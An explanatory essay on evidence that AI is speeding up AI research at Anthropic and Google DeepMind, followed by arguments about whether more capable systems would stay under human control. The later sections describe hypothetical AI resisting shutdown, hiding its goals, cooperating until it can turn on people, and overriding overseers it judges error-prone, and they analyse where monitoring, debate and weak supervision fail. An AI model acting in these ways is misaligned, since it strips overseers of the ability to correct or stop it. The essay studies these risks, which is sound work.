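The best-known figures on AI assistance come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

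Eight times as much code would not mean eight times as much research, even if every line were as good as before. A researcher might spend five days of a ten-day project writing code and five choosing what to test, waiting for runs and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes about 5.6 days. The researcher then finishes 1.8 times as many projects and writes 1.8 times as much code. Neither figure can go above two, however fast the coding gets, because the other five days of work remain.

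Anthropic's engineers did merge eight times as much code, so if they resemble this researcher, they must be writing far more code for each project. If the additional code is useless, the gain in research is still at most twofold. But code can sometimes replace deliberation, as when someone tests ten ideas instead of arguing about which one to test. Economists often model this kind of partial substitution by raising each input to the power of its share of the work and multiplying the results. With equal shares, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in code is fourfold and the gain in research drops to twofold.

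In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa applied several standard economic models of this kind, assuming that new code was as good and as concise as old code (Kwa 2026). In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. He presented this as his own opinion, said that others at METR disagree, and noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. One reader of Kwa's note suggested that a team might test many more product ideas and still find good ones only about as often as before. That seems a fair objection to the assumption about quality, on which most of the argument depends. Even if a researcher's output doubles, the company's models may not improve twice as fast, since the additional experiments still need chips.

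### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included some fifteen interviews. The METR staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal forecasts. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

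The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite of many tests that Cunningham and colleagues used to calibrate their model. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' models.

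A figure of 1.1 would mean almost nothing had changed, so the index alone does not establish a doubling. Drawing also on interviews and internal records, most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

These measurements depend heavily on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October. The technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when newer internal models were added. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at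 public models could still argue for a single jump in 2026 with no change in the trend. Including the internal models makes a lasting change look more likely. But Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, in which case even an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration.

### What caused the acceleration

Larger training runs produce better models, so growth in training compute, rather than AI assistance, could explain the faster improvement. But compute would have to have grown faster than before, because developers have been increasing it for years and steady growth would only have continued the earlier rate of improvement. METR examined Anthropic's compute figures for the different parts of training and was confident that this was not the cause. Its staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research was getting harder and, without faster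 growth in compute, some other input would have to rise a great deal.

Inputs other than AI could also have risen. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. New techniques can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four capability measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. It found none on the fourth, a test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because recent training has not focused on that kind of task.

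METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called the 80% estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

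A doubled rate might not rise any further, so it is also not yet the self-sustaining acceleration of the growth models. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, and thought there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its latest view.

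Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since it would apply even to a company with nothing to hide.

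METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. During talks with Anthropic, one team member received a job offer from the company and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Its estimate is best treated as testimony from well-placed and fairly independent experts, which is valuable but which others cannot reproduce.

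### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In October they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. The figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji and put little effort into their answers. The question also concerned each person's own productivity, not the speed of the whole company.

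Part of the difference between twelve and two could be real. Jones's equation accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. With λ at 0.5, twelve times the research labour speeds up discovery only about 3.5-fold, and waiting for chips would lower that further. People also use AI to do jobs they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Counting that as four years of progress saved would be wrong, because nobody would have spent four years on it.

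People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is a reason to distrust the kind of estimate behind the twelvefold figure. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for this reason, and for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff has similar problems. The median answer was about four times the output with AI, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

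A new trial would be better evidence, but trials have become difficult to run. When METR (2026) tried, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who would have gained the most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would lower the measured speed-up. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

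### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

Google DeepMind surveyed twelve senior managers and specialists, examined its records, and found no significant acceleration in its own research. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the findings, from the company's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, close to Anthropic's share, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. People were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs had failed.

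Two companies with nearly the same share of AI-written code reached opposite conclusions about speed, which is a good reason not to use that share to measure acceleration.

The findings differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Google DeepMind tracks its models with an index of 92 tests. After 1 April 2026, the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, which matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, so Google DeepMind could not rule out chance, but this does not show that the pace stayed constant.

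The two comparisons also use different dividing dates, October 2025 for METR's and around April 2026 for Google DeepMind's. If Google's research had already sped up over the winter, some of the faster months would count towards the earlier period and hide part of the change. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation at Anthropic, after seeing internal records normally closed to outsiders. An outside team with the same access to Google might confirm the company's account or find an acceleration that its staff had missed. It is also possible that AI helps Anthropic more than it helps Google.

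Google's leaders have described the situation differently. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create their next version, which is compatible with the safety report because he was describing assistance. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in an interview with the *Financial Times* at the end of November. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, he attributed the faster pace of development to advances in recursive self-improvement, while insisting that human oversight remained essential. Things may have changed in six weeks. But he was also explaining how Google had caught up with its rivals, and such a remark is weaker evidence than the company's own index.

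### Longer tasks and better experiments

How far AI could take over the rest of the work depends on what it can do without supervision. The most widely used measure of this is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model many software tasks, notes how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. By 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure accurately, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

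Models reached that level quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The length had been doubling about every seven months, which is a little over threefold a year, but more recently it has doubled roughly every four months, which is eightfold a year. However, these tasks have clear instructions and answers that can be checked, and a model that completes half of them still fails the other half, so someone has to identify the failures.

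Research also requires judgement about what to do next. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude still fell well short of people at choosing goals but was getting better at the smaller decisions within a project. To test these smaller decisions, the company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. The best model's answer was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had made poor choices, this does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between the two dates is more informative, although AI judges can be too generous to AI, as the Remote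 Labor Index found.

In the experiment closest to independent research, Anthropic asked teams of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23% in about a week. The agents scored 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

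None of this amounts to an AI system building its successor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. Anthropic also wrote in June that it had not reached that point. The evidence that AI assists the work is overwhelming at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI probably makes models improve faster at Anthropic, by an amount that could be small or large, but this remains unproved at Google DeepMind.

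### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of the company's work by AI. Its public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that a private version of the report was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

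METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

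Anthropic had not yet released its own assessment when METR published. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks on the speed of progress inside the company, including where it stood against its policy.

A company that waits for a clear measurement could be well past the threshold by the time it has one. Its staff use new models before release, and those models may already be helping to build the next ones. Outsiders see only the released models, so they would find out even later.

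## Arguments that a more capable system might not stay under control

With faster research, AI systems would sooner become more capable than the people who oversee them. Many researchers fear that this could lead to a loss of control, in which people could no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems whose actions matter to them. Good's hopes depended on the machine being docile, but people who expect a loss of control argue that machines will not be docile unless someone works out how to make them so.

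The argument that a more capable system might escape control has four steps. A system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. Most goals give a system reasons to keep running, gather resources and resist changes to the goal. Developers train systems to do well on a measure of success, which can differ from what they wanted, so a system may end up with a goal that nobody intended. If that system is also more capable than its overseers, it can prevail when its goals conflict with theirs. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or hateful.

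*The Problem* (2024), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses an argument of this kind to conclude that human extinction is the expected outcome if people build superintelligence with anything like the field's current methods. Critics have disputed every step of the argument.

### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the first step of the argument the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that more or less any level of this skill could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have calculating more digits of pi as its only final goal.

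Some philosophers think that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them. They could deny Bostrom's thesis, since a superintelligence ought to be able to discover such truths. Bostrom answers that a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be excellent at planning. Defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at planning, makes Bostrom's thesis easier to defend, but the definition is also the relevant one because that skill is what would make a machine dangerous.

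Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, in which superintelligent agents with almost any goals can exist, both as mathematical idealisations and as physical machines. Both versions are about what is possible, so someone can accept either and still think that a machine trained to do a job will probably want to do that job. The thesis rules out only the assumption that a clever enough machine would automatically be kind.

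### Reasons to keep running

Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more digits if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It will calculate fewer if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent that too. Greater intelligence, better technology and more computers would also help it calculate more digits. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence because agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things as means to those goals.

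The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which described "drives" that would appear in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people feel no urge to fill in tax returns but do it because not filing would interfere with their other plans.

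Even a modest goal might not limit the resources a machine seeks. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep recounting them, since each count slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. But this happens only if the machine has no better use for the resources and sees no drawback to recounting. Among other exceptions, Bostrom notes that a machine might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or gather no further resources because rivals already held them.

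In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, they say, it no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. This is a fair point about what counts as irrational, but it is less reassuring as a prediction, because a machine that plans ahead could foresee the effect of the change. If its goal were to compute digits, for example, it could see that abandoning the goal would lead to fewer digits.

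A more damaging objection concerns the step from what would be useful to what an agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He therefore separates three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
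- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that only the last of these would support the fear of catastrophe, and that nobody has established it. But people's other values keep most of them from robbing banks, and a machine might not have those values. Who is right therefore depends on which values real machines will have, unless someone can prove that nearly all values lead to the same behaviour.

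### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) attempted a proof of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states with moves between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent takes the route that brings the most reward over time. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of ½, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of ⅔, the average of the better of two draws.

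More options tend to be valuable to an agent, and shutdown leaves it with none. Suppose an agent can shut down forever or settle permanently in one of three other states, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on.

Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with the right structure, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this to at least three-quarters for a small example like the one above. They suggest that in Pac-Man, where dying cuts off a vast number of outcomes, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death optimal.

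Everyone in this debate accepts the mathematics, but they disagree about its relevance to real AI. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that machines would take resources at other agents' expense.

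Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. In the theorems, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and those goals could be benign, such as saving the whales.

He also proposes a thought experiment, Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the machine can move among forever but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then neutralise a dangerous machine by telling it about Dreamland. If a clever machine would instead recognise Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown, then we can infer little about its behaviour from the number of states, and the original argument depended on that number. This seems to me the strongest objection to the theorems, because their conclusion changes with how the modeller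 divides the world into states.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranged rewards describe different agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the numbers, he would be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of rearrangements that would make him a criminal, but it does not make him more likely to be one, because his values were not assigned at random. Similarly, Thorstad (2024) says in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that we need to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make.

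In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, but still reaches a different result from Turner and colleagues. Their agents care only about which states they visit, while Gallow's can care about the whole course of events, including their own choices. For example, an agent calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to dismantle humanity. When an agent with randomly drawn desires has only two options and they lead to different outcomes, it is equally likely to prefer either.

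Gallow does find some biases when the agent has more options or faces a series of choices. The agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that lead to further choices. This last bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably pull the trigger, because far more of the possible plans start with pulling the trigger than with the safe option.

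A bias toward an outcome can also leave that outcome very unlikely. For example, someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that understanding the danger requires empirical work on what goals real systems will have.

Thorstad and Gallow together show that the theorems cannot predict how the systems that companies build will behave, but those systems may still resist shutdown. A developer who rewards a system for finishing long tasks has chosen a goal that shutdown obstructs. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This argument does not depend on how many other possible goals shutdown would obstruct. How such a system behaves will depend on how well its training also teaches it to stop when told.

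### What training selects for

Wiener's bottle factory went bankrupt because it maximised output, as its owner had told it to. AI developers face the same difficulty. They cannot write down everything they want, so they reward something they can measure. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent trained to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When it entered an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. During training, an observer would have had trouble telling this agent from one whose only goal was to open chests, because both would pick up keys.

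Thorstad accepts that such failures happen and that they may be hard to detect in a system with an incentive to hide its goals, but he argues that nobody has given good reason to think they will become catastrophic. A machine that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly a threat. To be a threat, it would have to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that nothing outweighed it. He notes that many of the known examples involve very simple programs, and he expects errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

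Thorstad also doubts that a superintelligence would misunderstand its instructions. Russell had imagined one that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could run medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best. It refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad complains more generally that theorists imagine machines wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against it.

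GPT-4o's reply is good evidence that language models can tell what people mean, which makes Russell's story less plausible as a story about misunderstanding. But it is weak evidence about what a model would do, because a machine that understood what people want but was hiding other aims would give the same answer. Only tests of how real systems act, especially when obeying means giving something up, can distinguish such a machine from one that shares people's aims.

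### The off-switch game

If developers cannot be sure they have given a machine the right goal, it might help if the machine were also unsure what the right goal is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or press the off switch.

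Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human knows whether the plan is good, she allows it when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. That is 4 more than acting at once, so the robot does better if it leaves the off switch alone. This holds even if the robot has no instinct for obedience, because her decision is based on information the robot lacks.

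Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, she allows a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

| Human's error rate e | Robot acts at once | Robot waits for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

When the human's error rate is above 0.4, the robot serves her better by ignoring her. Sometimes this is clearly right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

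The 0.4 in this example is also the probability that the robot's plan is bad because, with these payoffs, waiting is better only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan should override anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same general conclusion, that a machine's deference depends on its confidence in its own judgement and in the human's.

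As a machine's judgement improves, it has less reason to defer to people, even though its growing capability makes a working off switch more important. If its confidence is justified, people gain when it ignores them. But suppose the machine is 99% sure of a plan that really has only a 60% chance of being good, and its human overseer errs 10% of the time. If a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −10, the machine acts at once, which is worth 2 on average, when waiting for the overseer's decision would have been worth 5. An overseer who understands less than the machine may be unable to tell whether its confidence is justified.

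Making the robot permanently unsure of what the human wants would not solve this, because a robot with too little confidence is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that its usefulness falls more steeply when it has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch and learn from those before deciding.

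The game's most important assumption is that the robot wants what is good for the human. Suppose instead that it values its plan at +10, whatever the plan is worth to her, and values being off at 0. If she judges perfectly and would stop the plan four times in ten, waiting for her decision is worth 6 to the robot and acting at once is worth 10. The robot could still learn from her decision whether the plan is good for her, but it does not care about that. The game gives developers a good reason to build uncertainty into a machine that already aims to serve people, but no method for giving a machine that aim.

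### Checking for harm in advance

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no method can work in general for checking what a machine would do before running it. With such a check, overseers might not need to trust the machine's goals. The paper was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021.

No checker can examine any program and always answer correctly whether running it would do harm. This follows from Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for all programs, whether they ever finish. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P inside a sealed simulation, where P can do no damage, and does something harmful only after P finishes. A checker that was always right about whether the new program would do harm would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes. This would work for every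 P, which Turing proved impossible.

The paper's title claims more than this argument establishes. Developers do not have to judge every possible program, and can choose to build one that people can prove safe. No procedure can determine for every program whether it finishes, but a program that prints one word and stops clearly does. Developers could also use a checker that can answer "don't know", and run only the programs it approves. They would reject some safe programs, but they would not run a harmful one.

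The theorem also has little to do with intelligence, since it applies equally to ordinary software. The practical obstacles to proving an AI system safe, which would remain even without Turing's result, are that nobody has a definition of harm precise enough to use in a proof and that people cannot read a trained system's weights as rules.

### Limiting power instead

Like Genewein and colleagues, MIRI expects machines to go well beyond human ability. It cites AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of Go and surpassed every human player within three days. Skill decides a game of Go because the rules give both players the same kinds of move, but outside a game, an AI system starts with whatever access people have given it.

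Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that superior intelligence would be enough for a system to escape human control. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and describes it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people need to limit AI's power. Engineers can already do this by giving a program only the access its job requires, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to require a system to perform reliably in less important work before they trust it with consequential decisions.

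Unlike the other approaches, restricting a system's access does not require overseers to discover its goals first. A system that cannot move money or reach the internet is less dangerous whatever its goals are.

One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It also disputes that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. A trial period, for example, works well for a machine that fails the same way in small jobs and large ones. But Bostrom's pi-calculating machine might cooperate with people until it expected to produce more digits without them, and then turn on them. A good record in minor work would then be weak evidence of how it would behave with more power.

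An AI system needs access to be useful. A coding agent has to be able to change code, and Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. Each new permission may look reasonable on its own, but the overseers who grant it have to anticipate what a more capable system could do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence does not automatically bring power, but their approach depends on people continuing to withhold power from AI systems even when granting it could make those people more money.

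## Experiments and incidents with systems stronger than their overseers

No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody can test whether people could oversee one. Researchers instead put a weak AI model, or a person who lacks the relevant knowledge, in charge of a stronger model and measure how well the oversight works. A few incidents at AI companies provide additional, rougher evidence.

### Weak teachers and strong students

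Companies train AI assistants partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, which works only while people can tell which are better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when a model learns from a supervisor that knows less than it does. The OpenAI team used a small language model in place of people. They trained it on a task with correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers and called its score the ceiling.

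Burns and colleagues hoped that a large student model would outperform its teacher rather than just copy it, because the student had already learned a great deal from the text it was first trained on. The teacher's flawed labels might be enough to show the student which task people want done, and it could then use its own knowledge to do it.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

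share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 84%. The share of the gap closed is (84 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.8. A share of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it has reached the ceiling. This student still gets 16% of its answers wrong, compared with 10% at the ceiling.

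Students beat their teachers in almost every test, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the gap was small and almost nothing when the teacher was very weak. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap. This is discouraging because companies rely on this task to train assistants.

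Simple changes helped on some tasks. When Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for trusting its own confident answers over the teacher's labels, the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest difference in size between teacher and student. Training a series of increasingly large models, each teaching the next, helped on chess but brought little improvement on language tasks and none on predicting preferences.

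When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell with longer training as it learned the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that the student's success depends on a good teacher and that developers should avoid training it too long on weak labels. But a developer who has no correct answers to check against cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall.

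Burns and colleagues name two reasons why supervising a superintelligence could be harder than their experiment. First, a model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting human mistakes, so it may learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the right one. Their large models had not been trained to imitate small models in this way. Second, the training text probably contained human answers to similar tasks, but nobody has written down superhuman answers for a model to learn from. The large models also had no aims of their own to protect, unlike the robot in the off-switch game that valued its plan regardless of its worth to people.

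### Debate before a weaker judge

A weak overseer might do better with help from strong models. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. They hoped each debater would expose the other's false claims, making honesty the winning strategy. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

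Three of the experiments used people as judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

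| Experiment | Judges | Unaided | One AI adviser | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% (51% in the adviser group) | 49% | 58% |

In the 2023 experiment, debate did help when the debaters were human. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% with a single human adviser. The AI debaters of the time were bad at finding useful evidence in the story. A year later, Khan and colleagues used better AI debaters and found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. This is probably the best evidence for debate, because it suggests that judges are more likely to find the truth when both debaters are more skilled.

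But hiding the story from the judge may make debate look better than it is, since debaters can quote passages the judge has never seen. People overseeing a superintelligence would be less capable than it as well as less informed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate still beat consultancy but was little or no better than letting the weak judge answer alone.

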